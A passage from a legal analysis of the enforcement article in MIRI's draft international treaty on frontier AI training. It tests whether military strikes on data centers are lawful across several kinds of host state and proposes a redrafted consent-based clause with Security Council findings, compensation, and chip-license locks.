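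A government may bring a claim for a company of its own nationality, normally one registered under its law. In the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* case, the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. If the American company holds the building through a subsidiary registered in D, as foreign investors often do, the claim against A would normally belong to D.

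Suing A directly is unlikely to work, because states are usually immune in foreign courts for what their armed forces do. A's own courts may also refuse to hear the case. The owner of the Al-Shifa factory sued the United States, and American judges dismissed the claims on the grounds that decisions about military strikes belong to the elected branches.

If D consented to the strike, the owner would have a better chance with a claim against D. Many countries have investment treaties that let a foreign company take the host state to arbitration. In 1990 a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to pay a Hong Kong company $460,000 for a shrimp farm destroyed during an operation by Sri Lankan security forces, because the state had not taken proper care to protect the farm. The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain but not with the UAE. D could answer that the investment treaty makes an exception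 for security measures, or that the company had broken D's law by allowing the training run.

The banks and hospitals may recover the least, even though they did nothing wrong. Cloud contracts and insurance policies commonly exclude acts of war. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council created a commission that paid out $52.4 billion of Iraq's money, including to foreign companies. Resolution 2817 created no similar commission for Iran's strikes. MIRI's draft has no compensation fund either, so a hospital that lost its records in a strike on someone else's model could receive no compensation.

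## A worked case and a redrafted clause

Suppose a company starts a training run at 9 a.m. on a Monday, in a data center with 20,000 H100-equivalent chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rates one such chip at 990 trillion operations a second, so at full speed the site would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours. Chips rarely run at full speed, however. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes half speed when it estimates training costs, and at that rate the run passes the limit at about 1 p.m. on Tuesday. The company plans a 30-day run, which would use about 26 times the permitted computation.

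State A, a party to the treaty, learns of the run on Tuesday at 1 p.m. and raises a concern at once. It plans to destroy the building with cruise missiles on Sunday night, when nobody will be inside. The site has its own generators, nobody has attacked anyone, and the host government knows about the run.

Both of MIRI's drafts set the same deadlines. If every clock starts on Tuesday at 1 p.m., they expire as follows.

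| Deadline | Expires | Computation by then |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours to admit inspectors | Wednesday, 1 p.m. | 1.9 times the limit |
| 36 hours to acknowledge the concern | Thursday, 1 a.m. | 2.3 times the limit |
| 5 days to answer it | Sunday, 1 p.m. | 5.3 times the limit |
| 12 months' notice to withdraw | The following year | Run finished eleven months earlier |

None of these deadlines keeps the run below the limit, but the first three expire with about four-fifths of the run remaining. A would therefore struggle to call a strike on Tuesday night a last resort, since inspectors could be in the building the next day. Because of the notice period, a host that announces its withdrawal on Monday is still a party, and bound by the treaty, when the run ends.

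### The same strike on six hosts

**A party that agrees.** On Saturday the host's president signs a letter permitting A to destroy this building on Sunday night with cruise missiles. The strike is lawful under the rules on force, as long as A stays within the terms of the letter.

**A party that objects on the day.** The president tells A on Sunday morning to stay out. Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, make the strongest case for intervening anyway. In their view, consent given by treaty belongs to the state and doesn't lapse when a government changes its mind. To end it, the state must leave the treaty, and it stays bound until its withdrawal is complete.

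Their argument, however, concerns ECOWAS, whose members let common institutions decide when to intervene, whereas Article XII lets A decide alone. Buchan and Tsagourias also quote an opposing view from Giorgio Gaja, a rapporteur for the International Law Commission. Gaja wrote in 2006 that a state may consent to a specific intervention, but that general consent letting another state intervene "on its own initiative" would conflict with the peremptory norm. Article XII closely fits this description of general consent. Niyo (2025), in *More Stick and Less Carrot*, still finds legal opinion divided, so the strike's legality is disputed, and A should assume that the objection is effective.

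**A state that has withdrawn.** The host gave twelve months' notice, left, and kept its chips. The strike is unlawful. Under the draft, such a state remains a target, but even Buchan and Tsagourias hold a state to its consent only until its withdrawal takes effect. If the host broke its promise to hand over the chips during the notice year, A may have a claim for that breach, but the breach does not give A a right to use force.

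If the host state never joined the treaty, the strike is unlawful because the state never consented and a training run isn't an armed attack. This would be true even if the run were 260 times the limit.

**A host that asks for help against the company.** The company ignores an order to stop, and the government asks A to act. The host's request is enough even if it is not a party to the treaty. The Institut de droit international's 2011 resolution deals with riots and terrorism, so it fits a data center only loosely, but its conditions are a useful checklist. The request must be specific and consistent with the host's international obligations, someone must notify the UN Secretary-General, and the operation must end by the agreed time. The host also may not use foreign troops to get around its own obligations. Since the building is empty on Sunday night, the host should also ask whether A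 could send engineers to shut the site down.

If the Security Council has authorized force and the strike stays within the resolution, it is lawful against any of these hosts, including the one that objects and the one that never joined the treaty.

| Host | Verdict | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Party that agrees | Lawful | Consent to this operation |
| Party that objects | Disputed; treat as unlawful | Whether treaty consent survives an objection |
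| Withdrawn state | Unlawful | Consent ended with membership |
| State that never joined | Unlawful | Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, with no consent or armed attack |
| Host that asks for help | Lawful | Consent, within the terms of the request |
| Any host, with Council authorization | Lawful | Chapter VII of the UN Charter |

A could lawfully carry out the strikes in the lawful rows without an AI treaty, and Article XII doesn't make any of the other strikes lawful.

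Treaty consent could make a difference if the host says nothing. Just Security's *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS’ Threat to Use Force in Niger* argues that advance consent is a sufficient legal basis until the state revokes it, which it may do at any time, regardless of the treaty-law rules on withdrawal. On this view, A could act against a silent party but not against one that objects. The Institut would still require a fresh request. A redrafted clause can use this middle position, because it gives treaty consent legal effect without imposing a strike on an unwilling government.

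### Two drafts that fail

A drafter who wants to take non-parties out of Article XII might simply delete the words that mention them:

> Where there is credible evidence that a State Party or other actor is conducting activities aimed at developing ASI, a Party may undertake Protective Actions.

This change does not fully repair the clause, because A could still invoke it to strike the host that never joined. A would answer that its target is the company, an "other actor", and not the host, but the missiles would still land on the host's territory. The withdrawal article would also still expose former members to strikes. A lawyer could find both problems in an afternoon by checking the new text against the six hosts. If nobody did, the problems would emerge at the Security Council after the strike, when A's ambassador cited the words "other actor". The host's allies could then argue that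 the clause still authorizes unlawful force and that the whole treaty is void.

The next attempt deals only with parties and tries to make their consent permanent:

> Each Party irrevocably consents to any measure on its territory that another Party considers necessary to stop prohibited training.

The clause handles both non-parties correctly, since it permits nothing on their territory. It fails for the party that objects. The word "irrevocably" is meant to settle the dispute over revocation, but if a state may always withdraw its consent to force, the word doesn't remove that right. Permitting "any measure" that another party "considers necessary" also comes very close to the general consent that Gaja rejected.

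This failure might appear during ratification, when a member of parliament asks which countries could bomb the capital's data centers, with what weapons, and who could stop them. The government would have to answer that any party could, with any weapon, and that nobody could stop it. If parliament approved the treaty anyway, the problem would return when a later government objected to a strike. Its lawyers would argue that the clause voids the treaty, and it might stop admitting inspectors during the dispute. The coalition would then have risked its inspections for a strike that many of its members might refuse to support.

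### A model clause, step by step

The replacement below uses consent for parties and the Security Council for everyone else. It starts by separating the two groups.

> 1. This Article permits measures only on the territory of a Party. It permits none on the territory of a State that has not joined or has withdrawn, whoever owns the site.

This paragraph removes the main reason for calling the treaty void. The drafters would also have to delete the sentence that keeps former members subject to Protective Actions, and limit the duty in Article I to helping with lawful measures.

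This change weakens deterrence more than any other, because a government outside the treaty would no longer face a written threat of attack and might decide that staying out is safer than joining. The coalition would have to make membership worth having, for example by offering supervised use of AI chips, as MIRI's draft already does.

> 2. Each Party consents to the following measures by other Parties at a site named in a finding under paragraph 3: (a) cutting its power and network connections; (b) pausing the training run by cyber means and locking the model's weights; (c) removing the chips; (d) destroying the chips, if the finding states that measures (a) to (c) cannot stop the run. This consent expires 14 days after the finding.

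Paragraph 2 supplies the express consent that Article XII lacks, and it now distinguishes a hack from a missile. It puts cyber measures ahead of destruction partly because they raise fewer legal difficulties. Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concludes that the vast majority of cyber operations, even disruptive ones, would probably fall below the threshold for force.

The one-site and 14-day limits matter as much as the list. According to Just Security, Syria agreed in 1998 to let Turkey take "all necessary security measures" within five kilometers of the border. Turkey cited that agreement to justify its 2019 offensive in northern Syria, which went much farther than five kilometers. Other states could see that the offensive had exceeded the limit because a distance is easy to check.

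A company that reads the list can prepare for the measures, for example by installing generators or keeping copies of the weights elsewhere. But a list of measures is a clearer threat than "Protective Actions", so this change may weaken the clause very little against a party.

> 3. The Council may make a finding only after inspectors report a run above the limit, or after the host has refused them access for 24 hours. It votes within 48 hours of the report or refusal. A finding requires two-thirds of the members, not counting the host. The Council also decides when the operation must end.

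In Cyprus, letting one state judge both the breach and the response proved dangerous. Requiring a vote also sets a firm condition on the consent. Buchan and Tsagourias, who defend treaty consent more strongly than most, accept that if ECOWAS used force in violation of its own voting rules, it would breach both Article 2(4) and its treaty.

The rule would not work with the two-member council in MIRI's later draft. If the data center were in the United States and the American vote didn't count, China alone would make the finding. The fifteen-member council in the earlier draft would suit the rule better, though neither the United States nor China is likely to welcome a body that can outvote it.

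Paragraph 3 delays any operation. If the Council calls an inspection on Tuesday at 1 p.m., inspectors enter by the same hour on Wednesday and report by Thursday, and the vote takes place by Saturday. Paragraph 4 adds a day's notice to the host, so the earliest operation is on Sunday at 1 p.m. The run is then about one-fifth complete, so this is soon enough here. But if the site had 100,000 chips and A still learned of the run on Tuesday afternoon, the company would finish on Sunday morning, four hours before A could act.

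> 4. The acting Party gives the host 24 hours' notice of the measure, the site and the time. The host's government may withdraw its consent at any time by a clear written or public statement. If it does, the measure may not begin, or must stop if it has begun. The host remains bound by the training limit, and the other Parties stop supplying it with AI chips until the run ends.

Under this paragraph, an objecting party no longer falls in the disputed row, because the treaty itself requires A to stop. Advance consent remains useful, since A may proceed if the host says nothing for 24 hours, much as the boarding agreements treat a flag state's silence as permission. A cautious coalition would still ask the host for a signed letter of consent.

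Deterrence is also weaker here, because a government that wants the run to continue can prevent a strike with a one-sentence statement, and the notice gives the company time to copy the weights to another country, though not to move 20,000 chips. The remaining options are the chip embargo, the other non-forcible measures available against a party in breach, and referral to the Security Council.

A coup would make it harder to know whose objection counts. Niyo suggests temporarily restricting a new regime's right to revoke consent when the clause exists to prevent such a regime from seizing power. An AI treaty has a different purpose, so its drafters would do better to use the ordinary rules on who speaks for a state than to write a special rule for coups.

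Once a party can refuse a strike without leaving the treaty, the length of the notice period matters mainly for the handover of chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months instead of twelve. A party might need to leave because a state outside the treaty is catching up, and the fastest frontier data center built so far took about four months. Four months might also be enough for the handover, since the draft treaty gives new members only 120 days to move all their large chip clusters into declared facilities. However, the shorter period would give the other parties less time to persuade the departing state to stay.

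> 5. Nothing in this Agreement permits force that the Charter of the United Nations prohibits, requires a Party to assist the use of such force, or limits a Party's right to defend itself or another State.

Under this paragraph, a member can close its airspace to an unlawful strike without breaking the AI treaty, and a NATO member can still defend an ally. The drafters should also delete the passage claiming that self-defense may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence, because a party could cite it to argue that the Charter already permits what paragraph 5 rules out. The coalition loses a threat that some governments may have believed, but it loses no legal right, because its members could never widen the right of self-defense by themselves.

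Paragraph 5 would not be enough on its own. If the drafters only added it to the old Article XII, the treaty would probably remain valid, but the article would contain both "authorizes" and "nothing permits", and governments could disagree about whether it allowed a strike on a non-party.

> 6. If the site is in a State that is not a Party, the Director-General sends the evidence to that State and to the Security Council within 48 hours, and offers the State an inspection.

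Under paragraph 6, the Council is the only body that can authorize force against an outsider that has attacked nobody and hasn't asked for help. The paragraph also gives the outsider a chance to answer, which MIRI's dispute procedure doesn't. In the worked case, the evidence would reach New York by Thursday afternoon, with almost 27 days of the run left. The Council can act within that time, but a company with a powerful protector will expect a veto. The parties could still refuse to sell chips or spare parts to the host without waiting for a vote.

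> 7. The acting Party pays for harm to people and property not involved in the run. If the finding was wrong, the acting Party also pays the host and the owner for what it destroyed. A fund financed by all Parties pays these claims, then recovers the money from the acting Party.

Paragraph 7 adds the compensation that MIRI's drafts leave out. At the H100 price in MIRI's draft, the 20,000 chips alone would cost about $625 million. A state that might have to pay that much has good reason to check its evidence, and to pause the run instead of destroying the building. For the same reason, it may hesitate when the evidence is good but incomplete. A rich country could accept the risk more easily than a small one, so without the fund, enforcement would fall to a few large members.

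### Replacing some of the lost deterrence

The model clause gives up most of the threat against outsiders, and against any party willing to object in public. MIRI's report mentions technical methods that could replace part of that threat. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters. Or manufacturers could build new chips with locks that let them run only while several parties keep approving a license.

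The license is much safer legally. Declining to renew it is closer to refusing to sell spare parts, though the party refusing would still need to follow the treaty's rules on when it may do so. Permanently disabling another party's chips after the host has objected is a destructive act on foreign territory, and some governments might call it force.

If the 20,000 chips needed a new license every Monday at 9 a.m., the run would stop after one week, at about six times the limit and with less than a quarter of the work done. The host's president could not restart it by objecting. But the locks would have to be built into the chips at the factory. A company that trained its model on older chips without them would face only the inspectors, the embargo and whatever the Security Council was willing to do.
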